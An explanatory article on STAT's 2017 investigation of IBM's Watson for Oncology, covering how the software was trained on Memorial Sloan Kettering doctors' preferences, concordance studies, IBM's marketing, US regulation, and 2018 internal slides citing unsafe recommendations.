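# STAT's 2017 investigation of IBM's Watson for Oncology

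## What Watson for Oncology was and how it reached a recommendation

Watson for Oncology was cloud software that IBM sold to hospitals from about 2014. A nurse or doctor entered the details of one cancer patient, and the software returned a ranked list of treatments. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, supplied the judgements behind the ranking. Such software is called decision support because it advises a clinician, who makes the decision. On 5 September 2017 the health news site STAT published an investigation by its reporters Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz. They found that the product fell far short of IBM's marketing claims and that no study had shown a benefit to patients. IBM and several of its client hospitals disputed that account.

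### From a quiz show to the hospital

Watson was originally a machine built to play the US television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In 2011 it beat two of the show's champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, in front of about 15 million viewers. IBM soon announced that it would offer Watson for medicine, but the original machine was of little use for that because IBM had tuned it to a single game. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, the later Watsons were separate products for different customers that shared a name and some language-processing and machine-learning technology.

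The cancer product began with an agreement in March 2012. Memorial Sloan Kettering announced a plan to combine Watson's language processing with the hospital's clinical knowledge, genomic data and case histories. It hoped to start a pilot with a few oncologists late that year and to distribute the tool more widely from late 2013, with lung, breast and prostate cancer first. Mark Kris, the lung cancer specialist who led the work there, pointed out that 85% of cancer patients are treated outside specialised centres and that new findings can take years to reach their doctors. The hospital also promised a system based on outcomes as well as evidence, but the product that hospitals later bought did not learn from outcomes.

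Much of the early business was in Asia. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok was the first hospital outside North America to adopt the software, according to The Nation Thailand's *Bumrungrad aims to grow more than 10%*. Manipal Hospitals became the first Indian client in December 2015. India then had one oncologist for every 1,600 cancer patients, a doctor there wrote in *Manipal, First Hospital in India to Adopt IBM Watson* (2015), a post on IBM's blog. By August 2016, six Indian hospitals were using the software and IBM planned to add 21 in China, according to *Can a Supercomputer Suggest the Best Cancer Treatment?* (2016), a STAT article that ran in Scientific American. Manipal also sold remote consultations for 9,500 rupees (about $140). Patients could upload their medical records and receive an online appointment and a report of the software's analysis, checked by Manipal's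 doctors.

US hospitals were late to adopt Watson for Oncology. Mukherjee (2017) reported in *IBM’s Supercomputer Is Bringing AI-Fueled Cancer Care to Everyday Americans* that Jupiter Medical Center, a 327-bed hospital in Florida, was the first community hospital in the country to sign up, with access from March 2017. IBM said at the time that the software covered six cancers and that nine more would follow within the year. By September, STAT counted seven, and IBM had changed its year-end target to 12.

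STAT's investigation, available in full as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, reported that more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, either with IBM or with intermediary companies. Only two American hospitals had adopted it. Clients paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, according to Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's Watson Health division. Consulting sometimes cost extra, and so did a link to the hospital's electronic records. Without the link, hospital staff had to type everything in.

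IBM had much more at stake than 50 hospitals. Its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, and in the latest quarter even the division built around Watson had shrunk. IBM estimated the health care market at $200 billion over the next several years and saw only one bigger opportunity for Watson, financial services, at $300 billion. Watson Health already employed 7,000 people.

News readers at the time often confused Watson for Oncology with another IBM Watson product, the Oncology Expert Advisor. The University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed a contract with IBM for the adviser in June 2012. It was meant to analyse the records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients, advise on care and find suitable clinical trials. *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) reported that the project cost $62.1 million over four years and never reached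 clinical use. MD Anderson shelved it late in 2016. University auditors criticised how the hospital had bought the system, but said their findings were not an opinion on its science or capabilities. IBM called the project a success that MD Anderson could probably have put to use, and told STAT that it was separate from Watson for Oncology. The distinction is fair, since a different hospital built the adviser with its own doctors, and its failure is no evidence about the quality of the advice that Bumrungrad or Jupiter received. However, medical records were a problem for both systems. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, told STAT that her team had spent countless hours trying to make Watson cope with the records' abbreviations, errors and shorthand. Clients of Watson for Oncology mostly avoided that problem by having people read the records.

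### One patient's route through the software

Doctors choosing a cancer treatment usually start from treatment guidelines, which are published standards for which treatments suit each type and stage of tumour. The best-known guidelines in this story are those of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. Harder cases may go to a tumour board, a meeting where specialists in surgery, radiation and drug treatment agree on a plan. Some studies call this a multidisciplinary team. At Manipal, 12 to 15 oncologists met every week for this purpose, according to The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* that such meetings are now the standard of care for complex cancers, but that heavy caseloads and limited time can make their decisions worse. Watson for Oncology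 was meant to bring a specialist's opinion to the choice of treatment.

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the software at a New Jersey cancer centre. One case was a 66-year-old woman with an early but high-grade breast tumour that had not reached her lymph nodes. The tumour had receptors for oestrogen and progesterone and was negative for the protein HER2, and a gene test indicated a high risk that it would return.

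Someone first had to turn a description like this into data. At Jupiter, the nurse Jean Thompson spent about 90 minutes a week on the task and then clicked a button labeled "Ask Watson". For the study *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme et al., 2021), one of two trained nurses at Bumrungrad typed in each case and an oncologist checked the entry. Manipal had connected the software to its computer system, so a query took a few clicks. IBM said the software could extract text from records if a clinician verified the result. Even so, when Manipal tested the product on breast cancer, two senior oncology trainees read the cases and entered the data by hand.

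These entries filled in a fixed set of attributes. According to Suwanvecho and colleagues, the breast cancer module had 270, and experts had verified that evidence supported using each one to choose a treatment. The attributes covered the tumour and the patient's family history, other illnesses, earlier treatment and organ function, and the software used whichever were relevant to the case. The result was a feature vector, a row of values in a set order (age 66, affected lymph nodes 0, HER2 negative and so on) that lets a program compare one patient with another.

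The next step is the least well documented. Enrico Coiera, a specialist in health informatics, examined the online appendix to the Manipal study, published in *Annals of Oncology*. He reports in Coiera (2018), *Journal Review*, that the vector went into an unspecified machine-learning engine, which presumably matched descriptions of disease to treatments. He thought the core of the product might be a statistical classifier, a program that categorizes a new case using patterns from earlier cases. He worded this cautiously because IBM had published so little.

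Each training case paired a patient description with the treatment that Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred. Suwanvecho and colleagues call these cases the system's source of "ground truth", meaning the answers that the software treated as correct. In each round of training, the software produced options for a test case, the hospital's experts scored them, and the scores went back into the system. Training for breast cancer took more than 550 cases, according to McNamara and colleagues. Advisory Board (2018) reported that the hospital began with real patients' data and later moved to synthetic cases that its doctors invented.

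Kris compared the process to training a young doctor, though a young doctor finds out what happens to the patients. He told STAT in 2016 that treatment results did not yet feed back into the software and that this goal was years away, as Scientific American reported. The software could reproduce a preference without any information on whether patients who got the preferred treatment had lived longer.

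The treatments then appeared on the screen in three colour-coded groups. Green meant "recommended", which McNamara and colleagues define as the approach preferred by a single hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Yellow or orange meant "for consideration" and covered alternatives supported by evidence. Red meant "not recommended" and marked treatments that might be unacceptable. One case could have several green entries. For the 66-year-old woman, the software proposed a combination of three chemotherapy drugs, cyclophosphamide, methotrexate and fluorouracil, but the three breast cancer specialists who reviewed her case all chose other combinations. The software could not recommend treatments for cancers the hospital had not trained it on, so the Manipal study had to leave out four rare kinds of breast cancer.

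### What the literature search did

The doctor could open supporting evidence beside each treatment. The software found this evidence through a separate process from the one that produced the recommendations. It used language processing to search a large collection of journals, textbooks and guidelines for articles that fitted both the patient's characteristics and the treatments under consideration, so the search needed a list of treatments to start from.

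Published accounts disagree about whether the software's recommendations came from the medical literature or from the doctors who trained it. McNamara and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM, write that it reviewed more than 300 journals and textbooks to develop its breast cancer options, which is close to what IBM told buyers. STAT's reporters found that the recommendations came only from the doctors' training. The more technical descriptions favour STAT's account. Suwanvecho and colleagues, whose study IBM paid for, place the ground truth in the training cases and treat the literature as a library to search, and Coiera got the same impression from the appendix. But Wu and colleagues describe a product with "limited" machine learning and a knowledge base that experts drew from US guidelines as well as Memorial Sloan Kettering's expertise, so STAT's finding may be slightly too strong,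 although people would still have decided the right answers in advance.

There was a good reason to build Watson this way. As IEEE Spectrum explained, top lung cancer specialists sometimes made decisions for which no article or guideline had the right answer yet, and the only way to capture those decisions was to watch the doctors make them. The drawback was that new research could not change the advice by itself. A newly published trial might soon appear among the supporting articles, but the green entry above it would stay the same until doctors in New York revised the training.

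Coiera also questioned how much of the work the software was doing. If trained people find the relevant facts in a messy record and decide how to score them, they may have done the hard part and left the software the easier job of classification. The Manipal study gave no measure of whether its two trainees would have coded the same patient the same way.

### Concordance

Researchers who tested the product mostly measured concordance, the share of cases in which the software's advice matched the choice of a tumour board or a single oncologist. The figure depends partly on what counts as a match. Suppose a hospital runs 100 patients through the software, and its doctors' choice is in the green group for 60 of them and in the "for consideration" group for another 25. Concordance is 60% if only the green group counts as a match and 85% if both groups do. Many studies counted both, and Coiera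 objected that the Manipal paper did not disclose how many treatments the "for consideration" group contained, since a long enough list will include almost any sensible choice.

Concordance is also a measure of process, which compares the software's choices with the doctors' and leaves out what happened to the patient. When the choices differ, it does not show which was right, because doctors do not always make the best decisions, which is part of the case for decision support. Because Watson's training came from Memorial Sloan Kettering, high concordance in Bangkok or Bengaluru meant that the doctors there chose much as that hospital's doctors would have. Low concordance could point to bad advice, but it could equally reflect a drug that local patients could not get.

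## What STAT reported in September 2017

Ross and Swetlitz wanted to know whether Watson for Oncology did in hospitals what IBM had promised in its marketing. They interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and artificial intelligence specialists, and looked at its use from South Korea to Slovakia to Florida. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM’s Watson supercomputer*, they recall hearing the official sales pitch and watching doctors and nurses use the system. They visited Jupiter Medical Center in June 2017 and sat in while doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained the software on bladder cancer.

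Reporting like STAT's can establish how a company built a product and what its buyers believed about it. It is less reliable for establishing how often Watson's advice was bad, because that requires counting cases. STAT depended for those counts on hospitals that had run their own comparisons.

Scientific American reprinted the full text on 6 September 2017, with a footer that misdates the original to 2016. Swetlitz discussed the findings on the radio the day after publication, in WBUR's *After 3 Years, IBM's Watson Disappoints In Cancer Care* (2017), which confirms the year.

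### Where the advice came from

IBM had long presented Watson as a machine that found answers in data. Almost two years after the *Jeopardy!* match, IBM, Memorial Sloan Kettering and the health insurer WellPoint announced IBM's first commercial Watson products. They wrote in the hospital's announcement, *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, that Watson had taken in more than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and could sift 1.5 million patient records, including outcomes, to offer treatment options in seconds. By 2017 an IBM sales representative was promising that the software could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, rejected the idea that training at a single hospital had biased the advice. "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have," she told the reporters.

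STAT found that the software created no new knowledge. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided which facts about a patient it needed and which treatments it should prefer, and they could enter a preference even when the evidence was weak. If that is right, DiSanzo's argument also fails, because a large volume of data can reduce the influence of one hospital's habits only if it affects how the software ranks treatments, and the articles she had in mind did not. IBM later said that she had been talking about Watson in general.

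The reporters saw how the doctors formed such preferences at the bladder cancer session, on Manhattan's Upper East Side. Five IBM engineers sat across a table from three oncologists, one each for surgery, radiation and drug treatment. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, ran the meeting. Within minutes the group was discussing whether the software should recommend removing the bladder in patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said the operation seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, did not help them live longer. Another option was more chemotherapy, this time with radiation.

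Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, called this the hard part. She said the doctors did not have a randomised trial for every decision, and without evidence they could not be sure that a treatment belonged in the green group. They still worked through a long series of patient types. A large body of research supported some of their answers, but many lacked such support or depended on what a patient would want. In later sessions they would reinforce the training with real cases from their own hospital. A doctor elsewhere would see the same green whether a treatment had done well in several trials or three specialists had agreed on it in conversation, although the articles beside it might help a careful reader tell the difference.

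Seidman openly told STAT that the hospital's bias was "very unapologetic", because vast experience was the next best thing to randomised trials, and that he wanted to share that experience with doctors who seldom saw the rarer cancers. Where no trial exists, someone still has to choose a treatment, and it is sensible to ask a specialist who has seen thousands of patients. But a cancer surgeon writing on the medical blog Science-Based Medicine replied that experience without trials can just as easily keep a useless treatment in use. The surgeon also pointed out that the design was circular, because Memorial Sloan Kettering supplied literature as well as preferences, and its doctors would tend to pick papers that agreed with them. The surgeon overstated this a little by describing the hospital as choosing essentially all the literature, whereas STAT wrote that it curated some.

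The hospital's patients were another source of bias. They are richer than most, and according to the blog, an unusual number have advanced disease and have already had several treatments. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, told STAT that the software would pick up biases of race, gender and class from such cases and make those biases harder to notice.

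Kris, who led the training, admitted that keeping the software up to date had been "a struggle". He gave the example of a presentation at a cancer conference that changed the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week, which was faster than Watson could be updated.

Some of the people using the software understood it differently. K. Adam Lee, the medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter, said the hospital told patients that Watson was like another consultation, "but it's a worldwide consultation". Kerri Ward, a nurse there, agreed. She listed 300 journals, textbooks and a national database, then added that Sloan Kettering fed in the clinical information. She therefore knew about Sloan Kettering's role but took it to be one source among several. Robert Garrett, the chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, thought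 the database held information on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

Garrett may have been thinking of a project that had barely started. In a blog post that summer about Watson's cancer "moonshot", IBM (2017) announced that Hackensack Meridian would pilot a version of the software with real-world patient data from the company Cota, with the eventual goal of basing decisions on outcomes. Garrett spoke as if the information were already there. IBM's wording made such mistakes easy. Its June 2017 press release in French and English, *ASCO 2017 : Des cliniciens présentent de nouvelles preuves de l’intérêt* (2017), attributed the treatment options to guidelines, the medical literature and training from patient cases, without ranking the three, and said that Watson "continuously learns" from previous interactions. A patient who hears about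 a worldwide consultation will probably give it more weight than a second opinion from one hospital in New York.

### What doctors got from it

At Jupiter, the reporters watched oncologists discuss a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer. Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the doctors had already chosen. "It's fine," said Sujal Shah, one of the oncologists. He told STAT that the journal articles Watson provided had given him more confidence in the regimen, but that the system had not directly helped him decide or given him any new information. One case is weak evidence about the product in general, but it illustrates what a hospital with its own specialists might get for its money in routine cases.

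STAT reported that doctors at Rigshospitalet, Denmark's leading hospital, agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and had dropped the project. Leif Panduro Jensen, who directs the hospital's cancer centre, the Finsen Centre, complained that the software relied too heavily on American studies and too little on large trials from Europe and elsewhere.

Region Hovedstaden and IBM Danmark had published a fuller account of the test in Danish seven months earlier, in *Kunstig intelligens og innovation i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017). Region Hovedstaden is the public authority that runs the Copenhagen area's hospitals. Between August and November 2016, three leading oncologists compared the software's advice with their own on 30 patient cases, using a method that IBM proposed and managed. The table shows where their preferred treatment fell.

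| Cancer | Cases | In "recommended" | In "for consideration" | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Lung | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Colon | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Rectum | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 8 | 14 | 8 |

Agreement was therefore 27% on the strict count, slightly below STAT's 33%, and 73% with the "for consideration" group included. Lung cancer accounted for seven of the eight strict matches, and the other cancers had one match in 19 cases. The samples are tiny, but the choice of count affects STAT's comparison of Copenhagen's 33% with rates of up to 96% in other countries. If those high rates counted both groups, as many of the studies did, the comparable Danish figures are 73% overall and 91% for lung cancer, and most of the contrast disappears.

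Some of the disagreements were still serious. Watson suggested more FOLFOX, a chemotherapy combination, for a patient who had nerve damage and whose cancer had grown during 11 earlier courses of it. In discussions with IBM's developers, the Danish doctors traced the differences to conflicting guidelines, different readings of the same research and gaps in the software's literature. They also learned that nobody had trained Watson to handle complicated treatment histories spanning several years. Region Hovedstaden and IBM Danmark describe the tested version as a late prototype, although IBM had by then been selling the product for about two years.

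The hospital's withdrawal was also less abrupt than STAT's summary suggests. In February 2017 the Finsen Centre judged that the software was not ready for Danish health care, or probably for the rest of Europe, but offered to help adapt it at no direct cost to itself. IBM wanted a Danish hospital to share the cost. That October, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Computer system could kill rather than cure, doctors warn* (2017), Jensen said he had proposed giving Watson continuous access to the newest European methods and testing it again, but that this did not seem to fit IBM's plans. By then he was describing the results more harshly, saying that at least a third of the suggestions had been completely wrong and that Watson had proposed drugs that would have killed a patient who took them again. The February account mentions no potentially fatal suggestion. Jensen may have meant the FOLFOX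 patient or another case.

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, South Korea, would sometimes ask Watson about a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and it would recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug that he normally used only when cancer had spread there. The study it displayed in support covered patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and Kang could not find out why the software had chosen the drug for this patient. The separate literature search may explain the mismatch, since it could find good evidence for the drug that did not apply to the patient. The taxane was not necessarily wrong, since Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors may have had a reason to prefer it. But Kang had no way to check, so he had little basis for following the advice against his own judgement.

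Other objections had little to do with medical science. Korean researchers reported at a breast cancer conference in 2017 that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended. In Taiwan, where doctors follow the same guidelines as American doctors, Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center expected the advice to be useful but said his oncologists would have to adjust it because they often give lower doses to limit side effects. Dutch hospitals had not signed up for Watson, and Martijn van Oijen, a Dutch epidemiologist who believed strongly in artificial intelligence for cancer care, told STAT that Memorial Sloan Kettering had no monopoly on expertise.

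Bumrungrad tried to adapt Watson to local practice by adding Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. According to Nan Chen, who managed the programme there, the doctors then saw little point in being told what they already did. This leaves hospitals with good specialists little to gain from adapting the advice, even though it may not suit their patients otherwise. Chen was more hopeful about hospitals without specialists.

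### Buying the name

In a companion story, which Becker's Hospital Review's *STAT* summarises, Swetlitz and Ross asked why a hospital would pay for advice its doctors did not need. Jupiter had run a television commercial that called it the "first regional medical center in the country" to adopt the software. Roughly three dozen people phoned about it in the next few months, according to the hospital's marketing director, Kathleen Ahern. Chen said that most of Bumrungrad's oncologists already knew the information Watson provided, though it could help doctors with less training. He said a technically advanced image was one of many reasons the hospital bought the software. He also said "we sort of have a bragging right" because Bumrungrad had been the first hospital to treat a patient with it.

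The publicity benefited both IBM and the hospitals. IBM and Jupiter announced their agreement together in South Florida Hospital News' *Jupiter Medical Center Implements Revolutionary Watson for Oncology*, and a photograph of Jupiter's tumour board later illustrated IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, a blog post on the value of concordance studies. This doesn't prove that either hospital bought the product mainly for show. Chen said there were other reasons, and the television campaign brought in only three dozen calls. But it weakens IBM's argument that growing adoption was a sign of the software's medical value, because a hospital that gains some prestige from a product has a reason to keep it whether or not it changes any patient's treatment.

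### The missing trials

STAT reported that IBM had not published any scientific papers on how the software affected doctors or patients. The only studies of it were conference abstracts, short summaries that give readers little chance to check the methods. All but one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. Most measured concordance, which is how often the software's treatment recommendations matched those of doctors.

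IBM's press release of June 2017 lists 11 pieces of evidence, none of which measures whether patients lived longer or suffered fewer side effects. Three concern other Watson products, for matching patients to clinical trials, discovering drugs and interpreting genomes. Most of the rest compare the software's advice with doctors' choices. One covers the opinions of oncologists in Mexico, and another reports up to 100% precision in matching Memorial Sloan Kettering's training data, which tests whether the software had learned what it was trained on.

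IBM was also selective about the numbers. It reported 73% agreement on high-risk colon cancer from a study at Gachon University's Gil Medical Centre in South Korea. The same study found only 43% for stomach cancer, as Science-Based Medicine noted, but the press release omits that figure. An entry for a 2015 study of past cases at Memorial Sloan Kettering gives no result. In a 2016 story that ran in Scientific American, STAT had described two studies from a 2015 meeting. One found over 90% agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, and the other found 50%. The second figure is low for software that was supposed to reproduce those doctors' preferences, though nobody outside could tell why without a full paper.

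Advertising made the gap easier to miss. IBM had put Serena Williams, Bob Dylan and Jon Hamm in Watson commercials. The "moonshot" post opens with a University of North Carolina study of 1,000 patients in which Watson found 300 therapies that a team of physicians had not, then moves within a few lines to conference reports about Watson for Oncology. The North Carolina result came from Watson for Genomics, a separate product that interprets tumour DNA. IBM named that product, but a hurried reader could easily have credited Watson for Oncology with the discovery.

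STAT went further and wrote that the lack of independent studies was "by design". Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean researcher and venture capitalist, suggested a motive. He said regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require a clinical trial before IBM sold the system to hospitals, and a trial that found only a marginal benefit would have been very bad news for the company. His explanation for the absence of trials is plausible, but it is an outsider's guess about IBM's thinking, and STAT printed no internal document to support it. Ossorio argued that a company should have to prove such a product safe and effective before anyone uses it on patients. IBM could not offer the usual excuse for thin evidence, that a product is still in development, because it already had paying customers around the world.

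### The Mechanical Turk

STAT compared Watson for Oncology to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "robot" of the 1700s with a human player hidden inside. The comparison is fair as a description of where Watson's advice came from, since in both cases people supplied the judgement and audiences credited the machine.

The comparison with the Mechanical Turk is less fair about secrecy. The Turk depended on nobody knowing about the man in the cabinet, whereas IBM celebrated Memorial Sloan Kettering's role in its press releases and used the hospital's reputation to sell the product. Many buyers still didn't grasp how much the training determined Watson's advice. Learning from human answers isn't deceptive in itself, either. A program that sorts X-rays also has to learn from images that experts have labelled. The surgeon at Science-Based Medicine thought some bias of this kind was unavoidable at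 that stage of the technology, though IBM had made it worse by relying on one hospital.

The comparison fails because the Turk's hidden player could see the board and chose each move during the game. When the nurse at Jupiter clicked "Ask Watson", the software applied judgements that the doctors in New York had made earlier about other patients, and none of them looked at this one. Watson proposed more of the same drugs for the patient in Copenhagen with nerve damage and a growing tumour, which an oncologist who read that history would hardly have done.

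## IBM's defence and the internal documents published in 2018

IBM responded on 5 September 2017, the day STAT's investigation appeared, with a web page called "Watson and Cancer: Get the Facts", which collected praise from hospitals, doctors and former patients. IBM said that the software had supported 14,000 people and that there was "no question that we are having a positive impact" on cancer care, according to *IBM publishes ‘Get the Facts’ webpage after STAT investigation* in Becker's Hospital Review. But a product that mostly repeated what doctors had already decided could have reached as many people and earned much of the same praise. IBM's clients made a better case by describing what the software did in their own hospitals.

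### The case for the software

IBM maintained that Watson for Oncology advised doctors rather than replacing them. If hospitals used it that way, an occasional bad suggestion would do little damage because a specialist would reject it, and a good suggestion might remind the specialist of an overlooked option. Andrew Norden, a neuro-oncologist who was Watson Health's deputy chief health officer until August 2017, told STAT that he didn't think any computing system was ready for use without "a measure of expert human oversight".

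S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India valued the time Watson saved. Scientific American reported that a tumour board of 20 physicians there typically studied its cases for a week and spent an hour discussing them, while Watson reached the same recommendation in seconds for most patients. This comparison slightly overstates the time saved, because it leaves out the time needed to read the records and enter the data. But Somashekhar added that for every case the board discussed, there were five it had no time for. A quick check against another hospital's preferences might catch some mistakes in the cases the board didn't discuss. Manipal's agreement figures could not show whether it did, because they came only from cases the board had discussed.

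At Gil Medical Centre in South Korea, patients met with five doctors while a television displayed Watson's advice. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, said the screen had weakened the custom of deferring to the senior doctor. A junior doctor could point to the survival rate beside a recommended treatment, and a senior colleague who insisted on another would be humiliated. Patients also received a packet of treatment options and articles, which they could use to disagree with their doctors. These are advantages when the evidence fits the patient. Taewoo Kang found in Busan that it sometimes didn't, and in those cases a junior doctor could win an argument against a senior doctor who was right.

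UB Songdo Hospital in the Mongolian capital employed no oncologists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen of Bumrungrad, whose company owned most of the hospital. Without the software, Chen said, generalists with little or no cancer training would have had to treat these patients on their own. "That is the kind of thing that IBM is dreaming about," he told STAT. Chen had an interest in the hospital's reputation, and he gave no results for its patients. His argument is still strong, because advice from New York doesn't have to be perfect to improve on a generalist's guess. However, IBM's assurance about expert oversight did not apply there, and doctors who accept nearly every suggestion without the training to judge them would probably accept a dangerous one too.

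Memorial Sloan Kettering's defence of its "unapologetic" bias also works best for hospitals like this one, which had no rival expertise to override. Andrew Seidman said Memorial Sloan Kettering based its training on clinical evidence wherever there was any. It answered the complaint that the software was too American by saying that it also supplied international journals, including the Lancet, the BMJ and the European Journal of Cancer. This was only a partial answer, because the articles did not determine the ranking of treatments. IBM's offer to customise the software for local practice, drug supply and costs addressed the complaint more directly.

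A year later, *The Shaming of Watson*, by the physician Joel Selanikio, argued that the press had been unfair. STAT had called it underwhelming when Watson recommended a regimen that Jupiter's oncologists had already picked. Selanikio found it astonishing that a computer could choose the same treatment as a specialist with more than a decade of training. His argument is reasonable, especially for places with no such specialist.

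Other parts of his defence are weaker. He called it silly of STAT to complain that the public did not understand the software's capabilities, but he omitted the more important second half of the quotation, that some of the hospitals using it did not understand them either. Two of his main examples, the MD Anderson project and the North Carolina study, concern other Watson products. He also conceded a large part of STAT's case by agreeing that IBM had hyped Watson relentlessly and that the system needed more data, clinical validation and peer-reviewed research.

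### Parachutes and pacemakers

Pilar Ossorio, the law professor, had told STAT that a company should prove such a product safe and effective before selling it. Norden dismissed the idea, saying that doctors accept many practices that no randomised trial supports. He said nobody had ever run a trial "of parachutes for paratroopers", because their value is intuitively obvious. He thought it just as obvious that doctors should have the best information when they make a decision.

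This comparison is weak because almost everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, so the benefit of a parachute is obvious. A cancer patient without Watson still has a doctor who chooses a treatment. The software can help only by improving that choice, and it might change nothing or make the choice worse. Norden's argument fits UB Songdo better than Jupiter, but someone would still have needed to check that the advice suited patients in Mongolia.

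Ossorio set out her position more fully in a law journal the next year. In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures*, Evans and Ossorio (2018) accept that trials before sale will not suit every product. Developers can use old images to test software that reads mammograms, because other methods have since established which patients had cancer. For software that gives advice based on thousands of facts about each patient, nobody may know the right answer in advance. The best test may be to put it into use and follow the patients. They don't discuss Watson, but IBM could have tried something similar with the 14,000 people it counted in September 2017.

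US law did not force IBM to do either. *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (Bloomberg News, January 2015) described a two-year lobbying campaign to keep Watson outside the rules for medical devices. IBM argued that the software was unlike a pacemaker and should not need lengthy clinical trials. Eric Topol, a genomics professor at the Scripps Research Institute who used Watson himself, agreed that it needed less regulation because doctors made the final diagnosis. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, wanted Watson to undergo the same trials as any device. Fierce Healthcare reported that IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying of all kinds between 2013 and June 2017. IBM said only a fraction of that went on health software.

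Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016. Section 3060 removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One of the five was decision support, provided the software does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. Its maker must also intend that health professionals can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone* (FDA Law Blog, 2017) suggested that this could hardly mean understanding the code, and more likely meant seeing the clinical grounds for the advice.

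Watson for Oncology did not clearly meet this condition. A doctor could read every article shown beside a green treatment without reviewing the basis of the recommendation, because the ranking came from training cases in New York. Evans and Ossorio note that, under the FDA's draft guidance of December 2017, doctors could not independently review advice based on non-public information. But they also point out that the law depends on the maker's intent, which is usually settled by the maker's own statements. IBM constantly said that the doctor decides, so the product would probably have qualified. If doctors then relied on such a product anyway, they would generally be liable for any injury.

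The exemption mattered less to Watson for Oncology than one would expect from the lobbying, because nearly all the hospitals using it were outside the United States. The FDA has continued to revise its interpretation of the law, most recently in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

### Norden's slides

On 25 July 2018 STAT published a second major story, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*. It was based on portions of two slide presentations that Norden had given in June and July 2017. The slides had circulated widely among Watson Health's managers. According to STAT, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Norden called the advice "often inaccurate" and mainly blamed Watson's training.

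He reported that Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the software on synthetic cases of invented patients. The training covered eight cancers, with the number of cases ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. One or two doctors had trained the software for each cancer. STAT's reporters had seen three at the bladder cancer session, so that count may not hold for every cancer, but even three doctors are far from the worldwide consultation that Jupiter's patients heard about. Nigam Shah, who studies biomedical data at Stanford, said buyers had been led to believe they were getting the consensus of the whole hospital.

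IBM's website referred in February 2017 to "thousands of historical cases". Eight cancers with between 106 and 635 cases each would total roughly 1,400 to 4,600, so "thousands" may have been accurate, but "historical" was not a fair description of invented patients. As late as May 2018, John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, said at an IBM event that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial ...", including historic patients and results.

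STAT had given a more favourable account in 2017, reporting that later training sessions on bladder cancer would use real cases from Memorial Sloan Kettering. IBM and the hospital may have changed their plans, or the plan may have applied only to bladder cancer. STAT did not revisit the question in its 2018 story.

Memorial Sloan Kettering said that it had used real cases in 2014, while the product was in development, and that IBM then decided that synthetic ones worked better. That choice is defensible for a product meant to reproduce specialists' current preferences, because old records contain old treatments, while doctors can pair an invented patient with whatever they would prescribe today. Jonathan Chen, another Stanford researcher, wanted proof that the invented patients resembled real ones. Doctors who make up a few hundred cases will probably think of the common patterns and miss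 some of the unusual combinations that turn up in a clinic.

One example in the slides may have been such a combination. For a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab (Avastin). Bevacizumab carries the FDA's strongest type of warning because it can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage, and doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Topol, who had opposed strict regulation in 2015, now called a dangerous recommendation from an algorithm "extremely worrisome".

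The slides also included complaints from customers. A doctor at Jupiter had called the product "a piece of s—" and told IBM executives, "We bought it for marketing". The doctor said the hospital had also hoped IBM would achieve its vision, but couldn't use the product for most cases. This is one doctor's opinion, but it is much better evidence for STAT's suspicion about hospitals' motives than Jupiter's television commercial. In the same month as Norden's first presentation, Deborah DiSanzo told STAT that physicians would revolt if she took Watson away.

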